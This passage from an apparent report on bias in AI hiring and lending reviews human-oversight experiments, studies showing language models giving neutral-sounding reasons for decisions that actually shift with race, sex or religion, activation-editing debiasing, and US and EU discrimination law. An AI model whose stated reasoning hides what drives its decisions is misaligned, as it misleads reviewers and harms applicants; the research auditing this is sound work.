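Schoeffer and colleagues and Goyal and colleagues both found that people see a model as less fair when its explanation reveals gender. But the gendered explanation narrowed a gap in the biography experiment and reduced approvals of women in the loan experiment. One possible reason, which neither study tested, is that a biography contains plenty of evidence about someone's job, while the loan applications gave participants little basis for disagreeing with the model. A lender that has deleted gender from its model will usually produce explanations more like the job-related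 ones in the biography experiment, so its reviewers are more likely to feel reassured than suspicious.

A large UK experiment suggests why. In *Credit where credit is due* (2025), a research note published by the Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues asked 8,860 adults to imagine they were loan applicants and to accept or challenge five decisions. Three of the decisions were wrong. In one, the algorithm had false data about the applicant. In another, it rejected someone who earned £180,000 a year solely because of a debt collection account. In the third, it ignored relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

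The first row of the table gives the percentage of participants who correctly challenged each error. The other rows give the change from the first row in percentage points.

| Information provided | False data | Relied on one input | Ignored relevant inputs | Felt able to challenge errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data available to the algorithm | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Inputs used and their importance | +2 | −6 | −11 | +6 |
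| Inputs used, importance, averages and data sources | +2 | −6 | −15 | +4 |
| The same, plus the exact decision rule | 0 | −18 | −20 | +4 |

In a study by Belton and colleagues, explaining an algorithm's logic made participants worse at spotting flaws in that logic but more confident that they could challenge the algorithm's errors. The researchers suggest that participants may have checked whether the algorithm followed its rule rather than whether the rule made sense. None of the errors involved bias against a group, and each type appeared in only one scenario. Still, a penalty for attending a women's college is also a flaw in the logic, and a reviewer could easily miss it while checking that the model had recorded the right college.

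Explanations can also be false. In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) had 294 people act as hiring managers and choose one candidate from each pair they were shown, with photographs. When a pair included a man and a woman, the supposed AI system always recommended the same sex. Some participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have changed the recommendation, such as a higher education score for the other candidate. These explanations were false for the mixed pairs, because sex alone determined the recommendation.

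Participants followed the advice 70% of the time when the candidates had comparable qualifications. Only eight people reported noticing the gender bias, but the question was optional and open-ended, so others may have noticed without mentioning it. In a later round without advice, participants who had seen no explanations tended to favour the sex the system had favoured, while those who had seen explanations tended to favour the other. But Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment on rental housing in which explanations made people's decisions less fair even after they lost access to the model, so the lasting effect of explanations is uncertain.

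### Professional recruiters and bankers

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who might do better than the public because they know which facts matter for a job or loan. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent the first system from discriminating. The fair system reduced gender bias, according to the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025). In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

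This is strong evidence against relying on professional experience to catch bias. The experiment compared fair advice with discriminatory advice, so it does not show whether explanations would help professionals more than they help the public. An experienced loan officer might recognise an input that has no plausible link to repayment, but might also more easily think of a justification for using it.

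Proxies in real models can be harder to spot than the one in the lending experiment. Goyal and colleagues made college the only strong proxy for gender in their data and used a simple model that adds up weighted inputs. A real model may rely on several proxies, each with only a small bar in the chart.

### What a reviewer needs besides the explanation

Reviewers expected to catch bias should also see the model's selection rates and impact ratios by group, and a warning beside any input that strongly reveals group membership. In the lending experiment, this information worked best when combined with explanations. The warning should appear on every application, because some participants forgot which colleges were mixed.

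Showing reviewers what the model would recommend without the suspect input may also help. Suppose the model approves applicants with scores above zero. An applicant's other inputs add up to +0.4, but attending a women's college subtracts 0.6. Her score is −0.2, so the model rejects her, but it would approve her if it left out college. Even after the disclosures, some participants in the lending experiment rejected applicants because the negative bars outweighed the positive ones, although removing gender or college would have reversed the balance. None of these experiments tested this kind of display, and it would work only for proxies that the auditor had already found.

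Reviewers also need clear instructions about when to override the model. One option is to require a second review whenever removing the suspect input would change the recommendation. Without such a rule, a reviewer who knows the model is biased still has to guess which applicants it has treated unfairly.

Even with all this information, reviewers are a weak safeguard, so it is better to correct a known bias in the model. An employer that can't change a vendor's model should at least test its reviewers by giving them applications with known errors, showing explanations to only some reviewers, and comparing their final decisions by group. Asking reviewers how confident they feel is a poor substitute, because in the UK experiment the most confident people were not the best at spotting errors.

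## What a language model's stated reasons and internals reveal

Before giving its assessment of an applicant, a language model can write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, that a reviewer can check for mentions of race or sex. But in experiments on hiring and lending, models often gave neutral-sounding reasons for decisions that changed with the applicant's race, sex or religion. Researchers who have a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can also examine and alter its internal calculations. This has exposed and reduced some biases, but the results depend heavily on the model and the method.

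### Searching for reasons the model leaves out

A model produces its reasoning in the same way as the rest of its text, so the reasons it states may differ from the ones that determined its answer. Researchers call reasoning unfaithful when they differ. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers biased models towards wrong answers. Accuracy fell by up to 36%, and the models wrote detailed justifications for those answers.

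In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for unfaithful reasoning about applicants. They sorted the applications for each task into ten clusters of similar text and showed a language model three from each cluster, without any decisions. The model proposed concepts that might sway a biased assessor, such as gender, writing style or fluency in Spanish. Another model then wrote two versions of each application, one that made the concept prominent and one that removed or reversed it. A third model rejected 42% of the proposed concepts, mainly because the two versions also differed in other ways.

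The audited model then decided on both versions and gave its reasons. The researchers started with about 200 applications per concept and doubled the number at each stage, dropping concepts that were unlikely to reach significance. They applied McNemar's test to the pairs where the two decisions differed, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of concepts.

Finally, a language model read the reasoning in the discordant pairs and judged whether it cited the concept as a reason. Stating that ethnicity was "not a factor" counted as citing it, but repeating a line from the résumé did not. The researchers called a concept an "unverbalized bias" if its effect was significant and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of discordant pairs. To save money, they skipped any concept that the tested model cited in more than 30% of its ordinary responses.

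They tested seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two sizes of Gemma 3, and Grok 4.1 Fast. The table shows how many had at least one unverbalized bias of each kind.

| Task | Applications | Favoured women | Favoured minority applicants | Other biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 models | 5 models | Spanish fluency (1 model) |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 models | 2 models | Good English (3), formal tone (2) |
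| University admissions | 1,500 | 3 models | 4 models | None |

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. None of the gender biases favoured men, and none of the racial biases favoured the majority group. For 17 of the 52 biases, the 95% confidence interval included zero even though McNemar's test was significant, probably because the researchers calculated the intervals with a method for unpaired samples, which makes them wider than necessary.

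To test the method, the researchers gave one of the Gemma models 40 instructions to apply a bias secretly and 40 to apply one openly. The method detected 34 of the secret biases and excluded all 40 open ones. The model that judged the reasoning agreed with human readers 84% of the time, and most of its mistakes were reporting a citation where the humans found none.

### How religion changed loan decisions

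In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application gave a minority religion instead of a majority one, or about 92 extra approvals across 2,500 applications. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version but said good credit outweighed it in the other. It didn't cite religion in its reasoning for either version. Across all the cases where the decision changed with the religion, the model cited religion in its reasoning 12.4% of the time.

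The reported p-value implies that roughly 350 decisions flipped, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. Some of these flips were probably random, because the researchers set the temperature to 0.7 instead of zero. Random flips should be equally common in both directions, so religion has to explain only the surplus of 92, or 26% of the flipped cases. A model that cited religion in all 92 would still have fallen below the 30% threshold. The actual citation rate of 12.4% is less than half of 26%, so the reasoning probably omitted religion in many of the cases where it mattered.

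The same model's treatment of ethnicity is harder to explain away. Its approval rate was 6 percentage points higher for applicants described as belonging to a minority, and its reasoning mentioned ethnicity in 1.7% of the cases where changing ethnicity flipped the decision. In one application, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application listed him as Caucasian, the reasoning described the income as suspiciously high for his job and raised the possibility of fraud. When it listed him as African American, the reasoning described the income as strong, and the model approved the loan. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the reasoning changed this much.

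The method can find only concepts that the first model proposes. It also excludes any bias that the audited model mentions in its responses. One race-related concept appeared in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's, and Grok's responses sometimes added that such details were irrelevant to lending. The method found no unverbalized biases in Grok's university admissions decisions, largely because the researchers had filtered out 87% of the concepts. An applicant is no better off if the model mentions race and race still affects the decision, so auditors should also test the concepts that the model mentions.

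Arcuschin and colleagues describe each result as a candidate for further audit, not a finding of discrimination. For example, Gemma 3 12B approved loan applications written in flawless English 3.5 points more often than versions with grammatical errors. Such errors can be a proxy for national origin, but an auditor would still have to find out whether they predict repayment for other reasons.

### Whether biased reasoning and biased answers go together

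Reading a model's reasoning would still be a useful screen if biased decisions usually came with biased reasoning. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five small models and questions about 11 kinds of social bias. A typical question describes two people from different groups and asks which of them committed a crime, when the text may not contain enough information to tell. A larger model judged whether the reasoning was biased, and the researchers compared its judgments with the small models' answers.

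The correlation was below 0.6 for every model and every kind of bias, and ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56 for age, nationality and socioeconomic status. Even at 0.56, bias in the reasoning accounts for only about 31% of the variation in the answers.

The true link may be stronger, because the researchers counted every wrong answer as biased, including ordinary mistakes, and the larger model's verdicts may also contain errors. The test did not involve hiring or lending, but it did show that reasoning can affect answers. Models generally gave better answers when the researchers supplied unbiased reasoning that the same models had written earlier, and biased reasoning made their answers worse.

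*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) used automatic classifiers to label 27,308 chains of thought from five models. Explicit statements of gender bias were only one of several behaviours associated with biased answers, so a reviewer who searched only for such statements would miss the other behaviours.

Asking a model to reason does not reliably make it fairer. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) had three models predict income, reoffending and credit card default, with and without reasoning. They used 41,404 pairs of profiles that differed only in the person's stated sex or race. The models gave the two profiles different predictions in 1.7% of pairs without reasoning and 8.6% with it. Reasoning removed 620 of the original differences but created 3,508 new ones.

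Yet the gaps between groups changed by at most 3.5 percentage points, growing in four of the nine combinations of model and task and shrinking in another four. Most of the new differences evidently cancelled out. Any small change in wording can alter a long chain of reasoning, so changing an irrelevant detail, such as a reference number, might also have flipped many decisions. The study is stronger evidence that reasoning makes individual decisions less stable than it is that reasoning makes models favour one group.

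Training a model to reason may not make it more open about its reasons. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, with a related model that had not. In the loan task, their filter for cited concepts removed almost the same share for both models, 97.0% and 97.2%.

### Company details, selectivity and college names

Realistic prompts can create gaps between groups that a model's stated reasoning does not reveal. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on 111 real résumés from information technology workers, with names and pronouns changed to signal race and gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, these instructions seemed to work, and the racial gaps in four open-weight models were under 2 percentage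 points.

The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". Asking these three for brief reasoning removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (The researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in this last test, because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.)

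The gaps averaged up to 12 points across the four instructions and reached 15 points with some individual ones. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Meta's description included a passage about people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged this pattern, but the gaps stayed about the same size after the researchers deleted the passage.

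These gaps are several times larger than those Gao and colleagues found in their matched-application test, where the largest racial gap was 3 points. The studies used different models, résumés and prompts, so it is hard to say why. Karvonen and Marks did not include detailed job descriptions, which real employers would normally provide. A model may rely more on other cues when it has little information about the job.

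The researchers also removed the names from the résumés and added a line saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni technology network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The open-weight models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges. The researchers matched the colleges by region and broad academic standing, but acknowledge that a college's name can signal prestige and other things besides race.

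In the tests where models gave reasons and showed a significant gap, the researchers searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no mention of race or gender as a reason. The prompt had asked for only one or two sentences, which left little room for such a mention. The researchers then examined Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning in a test where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. The reasoning never acknowledged race or gender in any of the 63 résumés where the decision flipped.

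In one example, the model accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams and rejected it under the name Todd Baker. Its reasoning mentioned about twenty years of experience both times, mostly in the military and government. For Williams, the reasoning was that skills from this experience would transfer to a technology company, while for Baker the same background was a reason to doubt that he belonged in the top group. Either explanation would seem reasonable to a recruiter who saw only one of them.

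### Moving race and gender to a neutral midpoint

Telling the models not to discriminate had failed, so Karvonen and Marks altered the models' internal calculations. At each layer, a language model represents every word or part of a word as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in space, and some concepts correspond roughly to a direction in that space.

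To find a direction for race, the researchers ran a separate set of invented decision scenarios through each model and averaged the activations for scenarios about White people and about Black people. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number by its usual spread, and scaled the result to a length of 1. They found a gender direction in the same way. The neutral point for each direction is

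b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u)

where u is the direction, and r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' average activations. The product r₁·u measures how far r₁ lies along the direction. While the model reads a résumé, each activation v is replaced with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose the White average lies at 3 along the race direction and the Black average at 1, so the midpoint is 2. An activation at 2.8 moves down to 2, and one at 0.9 moves up to 2. The rest of each activation stays the same. The researchers did this for race and gender together, at every layer and for every word.

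The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1 point. The edit also reduced the gap between colleges, even though the directions came from invented scenarios that didn't involve colleges. This is the best evidence that the models were responding to what the college suggested about race, not just to its prestige.

The table shows what else changed. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the acceptance rates come from the realistic hiring prompts.

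| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The models lost little general ability, except for Gemma-3 12B. The researchers also tried deleting the race and gender components instead of moving them to a midpoint, but this severely damaged the Gemma-3 models.

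Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to bias correction, but this can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point gap between two groups of equal size by raising the lower one would add 6 points to the overall rate. Closing race and gender gaps of that size together would add about 12. The edit must therefore have made this model more lenient in general, which an employer would want to know before using it.

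### An edit that transferred poorly

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success with two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They gave the models short invented profiles of university and job applicants whose names suggested their race. Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with White names and about 50% of those with Black names. Telling Gemma not to discriminate made its bias worse in both admissions and hiring.

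The researchers looked for a "race subspace", a part of the activations larger than a single direction. They trained a search procedure to find a subspace where copying one applicant's values to another changed the decision in the same way as swapping their names. In Gemma, the two changes had the same effect for up to 85% of test pairs. The researchers then replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average across all races.

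This reduced Gemma's bias score, which measures how much decisions on the same qualifications vary by race, by 58% in admissions and 38% in hiring. But it partly overcorrected. In admissions, the acceptance rate for Black names rose to about 63% and the rate for White names fell to 57.5%, so a 12-point gap favouring White names became a 5-point gap favouring Black names.

Editing the admissions subspace also reduced bias in hiring, but it failed when the researchers presented the admissions profile as a bulleted list. The bias score fell from 9.5 to 3.1, but the acceptance rate fell from 41% to 4%, which left little room for differences between groups. When the profile explicitly stated the applicant's race, the edit worked no better than averaging all the activations at that layer. The results for Llama were even weaker.

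Karvonen and Marks designed their test with this failure in mind, and their edit worked on résumés and prompts very different from the scenarios used to find the directions. They used larger models and altered every layer, whereas Nguyen and Tan changed one layer at the last word of the prompt. Neither study tested which of these differences mattered. An auditor should therefore check an edit on the employer's own prompt and recheck it after any change to the format.

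### Hidden differences in perceived expertise

Internals might also reveal a bias that has not yet affected any decision. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such a bias in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They subtracted each model's average activations for novice statements, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic", from its average activations for expert statements. An applicant's or user's "expertise score" is how far the model's activations lie along the resulting direction.

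To check that the direction mattered, the researchers pushed the models' activations along it, a technique called steering, while the models assessed 111 résumés. The table shows the percentage of candidates each model recommended hiring.

| Model | Pushed towards novice | No steering | Pushed towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
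| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Steering along this direction can clearly change decisions, but this does not show that ordinary decisions depend on it. When Llama-3-8B was not steered, the candidates it rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. Steering also applies a strong push, which in a related test was five to ten times the average difference between expert and novice statements.

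That test asked the models questions from 20 occupations, each followed by a phrase such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm low income". The researchers measured the expertise score and the reading level of the answer, since a model might give simpler answers to people it treats as less expert. They report that expertise scores varied by race, gender and income, while reading levels hardly varied by race or gender. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, expertise scores were higher for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users. The researchers conclude that tests of outputs underestimate the bias within models.

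The evidence for race and gender is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The caption of the paper's main chart reports no significant differences by gender or race. The paper does report significant differences within particular occupations, but with 20 occupations, three models and several groups to compare, some would appear by chance. Income, by contrast, also affected the reading level of the answers, so an ordinary test of outputs could have found its effect.

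The hiring results have a similar problem. The main text says that the internal signals that influence hiring differ between groups even though hiring rates do not, but the appendix reports no significant differences by race or gender in hiring rates or expertise scores. In Gemma-2-9B, the average scores for the four combinations of race and gender ranged only from 67.0 to 67.3. The hiring rates are not strong evidence of fairness either. With 111 résumés per group, the confidence intervals for the two Gemma models extend 7 to 9 points in each direction, so the comparison could easily have missed a 5-point gap.

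### When internal evidence helps an audit

Internal evidence is most useful for finding out why a gap exists. A matched-application test can show that a model favours graduates of one college, but it can't easily show whether the model is responding to race or to the college's prestige. If neutralising a race direction closes the gap, race becomes the more likely explanation. The auditor should also neutralise a random direction for comparison, and check that acceptance rates and accuracy have not changed much. In one of Nguyen and Tan's tests, removing a random part of the activations reduced the bias score to zero because the model then rejected everyone.

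Internals are less useful for discovering an unknown bias. To find a direction, the auditor must first choose a concept and collect examples of it. Karvonen and Marks studied only Black and White people and men and women, so their edit was not designed to remove age or disability bias. They also tried to predict from internals which models would become biased in realistic prompts. They saw a suggestive pattern, but had too few models and too many ways of analysing them to draw a conclusion. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses counterfactual experiments to evaluate explanations of model behaviour, found no improvement from interpretability tools.

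A model's activations can encode an applicant's race without affecting its decisions, so finding race there is not by itself evidence of discrimination. The auditor also needs to show that changing the representation of race changes decisions, and that this representation differs enough between real applicants to affect their outcomes.

Most employers can't do any of this, because vendors such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their main models. An employer can ask the vendor to run the tests, but would have to trust the results. Testing matched applications in the employer's real prompt doesn't require the weights, and it would have revealed every hiring gap that Karvonen and Marks found. The model's written reasoning is still worth keeping, because a reason that cites a protected attribute, or an obvious proxy for one, shows the auditor what to test next. The auditor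 should run the same tests even if the reasoning never mentions race or sex.

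## Deciding whether a measured gap is discrimination

An audit can show how large a gap is and often what causes it. Whether the gap is unlawful depends on the claimant's theory of discrimination and the defence the lender or employer can offer. US law has two main theories, disparate impact and disparate treatment, and evidence central to one can be nearly useless for the other.

### The steps of a disparate-impact case

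A disparate-impact case in hiring has three steps, according to the University of Miami Law Review article *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*. The applicant first identifies a specific, neutral-looking practice and shows that it has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the applicant can still win by proposing an alternative that the employer refused to adopt and that would have met its needs without a significant impact.

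Until July 2026, US credit regulations described a similar test. A practice that harmed one group more than others was unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way.

Selection rates, impact ratios and significance tests provide the evidence for the first step. The claimant also has to connect the gap to a particular practice. For example, a low approval rate for Black applicants at Earnest would not by itself show whether the scorecard or the knockout rules caused it. An auditor can find out by rerunning the applications without each rule in turn. Averaging attributions by group helps the auditor decide which inputs to examine first. If nobody can separate the parts of a decision process, US employment law lets an applicant challenge the process as a whole. Swapping names on applications adds little here, because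 a neutral rule treats identical applications alike.

For the second step, the lender or employer needs evidence that the practice predicts an outcome that matters, such as repayment or job performance. It should check that the prediction holds within each group and that an input still helps predict the outcome once the model accounts for the protected attribute. A SHAP chart can't justify using an input, because it shows only that the model relies on that input. Employers often have a weaker case than lenders because their outcome data are poor.

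The third step calls for a search for other models, and an auditor can run one before anybody sues.

### Disparate treatment and proxies

In a disparate-treatment case, the claimant must show that the lender or employer decided because of a protected attribute. The evidence is sometimes direct, such as the age limits that the EEOC accused iTutorGroup of programming into its software. Otherwise courts have to infer the reason. Under the framework the Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), a qualified applicant shows that the employer rejected them and kept looking for someone else. The employer then gives a non-discriminatory reason, and the applicant tries to prove that it is a pretext.

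A gap in selection rates is usually weak evidence of disparate treatment on its own. Matched-application tests are much more useful, because a model that changes its decision when only the name changes is responding to the name. The list of inputs and the developers' notes on why they chose them also matter. Explanations can help expose a pretext. If a lender blames a refusal on a short credit history, but resetting that input would not have changed the score, the stated reason is false. A false reason does not prove that the true one was race, though a court may infer that it was.

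A proxy can be lawful under one theory and unlawful under the other. In the earlier credit union example, a lender that penalised the account to keep out members of the minority group would commit disparate treatment. But the penalty would barely change the group's approval rate, so a disparate-impact case would probably fail at the first step.

A lender might use the default rate at an applicant's college purely because it predicts default, which is not disparate treatment. The variable would still fail a disparate-impact test if it lowers the scores of many Black applicants and a model without it works equally well. Predictive power can justify using a proxy under disparate impact, but it is no defence to disparate treatment if the lender chose the proxy for what it reveals about race.

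Proxies that a model learns on its own are harder to classify. In the loan clerk example, nobody at the lender chose zip code to stand in for race, so there is little evidence of intent. A disparate-impact claim would be strong, because zip code predicts the clerk's past bias and not the risk of default. Intent becomes harder to judge after an audit, because the lender then knows what the input does. In a 1979 constitutional case, *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney*, the Supreme Court held that knowing about a harmful effect is not the same as intending it. Still, if a lender discovers such a proxy and keeps it without a business reason, a claimant could cite that decision as evidence of intent.

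### Credit law after April 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July. The amended text says that the Act does not provide for an "effects test", the regulation's term for disparate impact. The new official commentary, reproduced in the National Consumer Law Center's article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, allows neutral criteria unless they work as proxies that a lender designed or applied to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic. Under this reading, a lender could use college default rates even if they produced a large and avoidable gap, provided it did not choose them to produce that gap.

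The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued on 27 May 2026 to overturn the rule. One of them, SolasAI, sells fairness-testing tools, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. The plaintiffs argue that ECOA itself permits disparate-impact claims, so the CFPB had no power to abolish them. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog for the finance industry, the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so lenders are subject to the new version. The court's schedule for written arguments runs to 12 January 2027.

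Courts do not have to accept the CFPB's interpretation, so borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under ECOA and ask a judge to reject that interpretation. They face an extra obstacle because ECOA protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

Mortgage lenders have gained much less from the CFPB's change because the Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, home equity loans and other credit secured on a home, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. The US housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but a repeal would not overturn the Court's decision. According to an earlier post on Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the CFPB's change will probably matter most for credit cards, car finance, personal loans and some business lending.

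State laws cover some of these loans. New Jersey's regulations expressly allow disparate-impact claims in lending, housing and employment, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may break state law. A national lender that dropped its disparate-impact testing after July 2026 would therefore take a considerable risk.

In a July 2025 settlement with Massachusetts, Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to set up written policies, fair-lending tests and regular reports to the Attorney General. The state objected to Earnest's use of the college default rate, to a knockout rule that rejected applicants who lacked at least a green card, and to the company's failure to test its models for disparate impact. Student loans fall outside the Fair Housing Act, so a borrower with a similar complaint today would depend largely on state law. Earnest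 denied the allegations and the case settled without setting a precedent, so no court has decided whether a college's default rate is a justified input.

### Employment law and the Workday case

Disparate impact remains part of US employment law because Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close all investigations of disparate-impact claims, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. One of those claims was a delivery driver's complaint against Amazon. She sued the agency, but a judge dismissed her case in November 2025 for lack of standing. Workers and applicants can still sue employers directly.

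The most prominent such lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023 against a company whose software helps employers sort applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's AI tools and was rejected every time. His résumé lists Morehouse, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs argue could have indicated his race (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed disparate-impact claims to continue. Workday denies discriminating. It says its tools evaluate only qualifications and its customers make the decisions.

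On 6 March 2026, Judge Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have held the opposite, so the same age gap could support a claim in California but not in Illinois or Florida. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

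On 22 June Lin ruled that California's anti-discrimination law can apply to applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Under that law, Workday can be directly liable for its part in screening applicants. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through proxies such as gaps in employment (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). The ruling allows the plaintiffs to try to prove these claims, but no court has found that Workday's software discriminates.

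The current dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave preliminary approval to a collective age claim that applicants over 40 could choose to join. More than 15,000 people have joined. The standard for preliminary approval is low (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and the court looks more closely after the two sides exchange evidence. On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to approve nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the age collective. Judge Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

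Workday's arguments, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), show how hard it can be to connect a gap to one practice. Two companies built the three features that the plaintiffs challenge and trained them on different data, and each employer decides which features to switch on and how to configure them. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the age claim. It adds that the data contain no ages and that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

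Workday argues that the plaintiffs reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that did not. This is weak evidence about the features' effects, because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been unsuccessful everywhere. Comparing the selection rates of older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer would be far more informative.

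The plaintiffs have struggled to get the data for such a comparison. On 29 May a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not control its customers' applicant records and so did not have to produce them. According to Maatman and colleagues, the plaintiffs had already subpoenaed third parties, some of which told them to get the data from Workday. The judge also ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. An applicant may therefore have to prove a gap without seeing the vendor's measurements of it.

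### Duties in the EU

EU equality law bans indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The ban covers race and sex in employment and lending, but age only in employment.

The AI Act adds duties for the developers and users of high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants or score individuals' credit. These duties were to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. Developers will have to manage risks, check their data for bias and keep technical records. Employers and lenders will have to tell applicants that they are using the system and assign trained people to oversee it. Lenders will also have to assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The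 Act sets no minimum impact ratio, so meeting its requirements would not settle whether a gap is indirect discrimination.

### The case for and against disparate-impact liability

The legal argument over ECOA is mainly about its wording. The CFPB points out in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws whose text refers to the consequences of actions. It finds no such language in ECOA, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other attributes. NCLC replies that the Court drew on similar wording when it first recognised disparate impact in employment. NCLC also cites a 1976 Senate report that said courts were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices, and 50 years in which regulators read the law that way.

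The report is unusually direct evidence of what Congress wanted, but the current Supreme Court gives more weight to a statute's text. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Court, which it thinks may well side with the CFPB.

The policy arguments also apply to hiring. Supporters of disparate-impact liability say that an intent test misses much of the harm models can do, because a developer can build a model that disadvantages a group without meaning to or even noticing. An intent test may also give lenders a reason not to measure their gaps, since a lender that never measures them can't be accused of knowing about them.

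Critics respond that holding companies liable for gaps encourages them to think about race when they design their policies, which anti-discrimination law is supposed to prevent. The CFPB adds that lenders may avoid new or cheaper methods if they can't predict how those methods will affect each group. An industry group told the agency that lenders already have every incentive to lend to creditworthy people. Other supporters of the rule noted that the ban on disparate treatment still covers proxies that a lender uses intentionally.

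The incentive argument is only partly convincing. A lender has good reason to look for profitable borrowers its model misses, but much less reason to choose the fairer of two equally profitable models, or even to find out which is fairer. The concern about race-conscious design is more serious, because a search for a less discriminatory alternative has to compare results by group. The threat of liability can also make companies less open about testing, since those that fear lawsuits have a reason to run their tests through lawyers, as Workday did.

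### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

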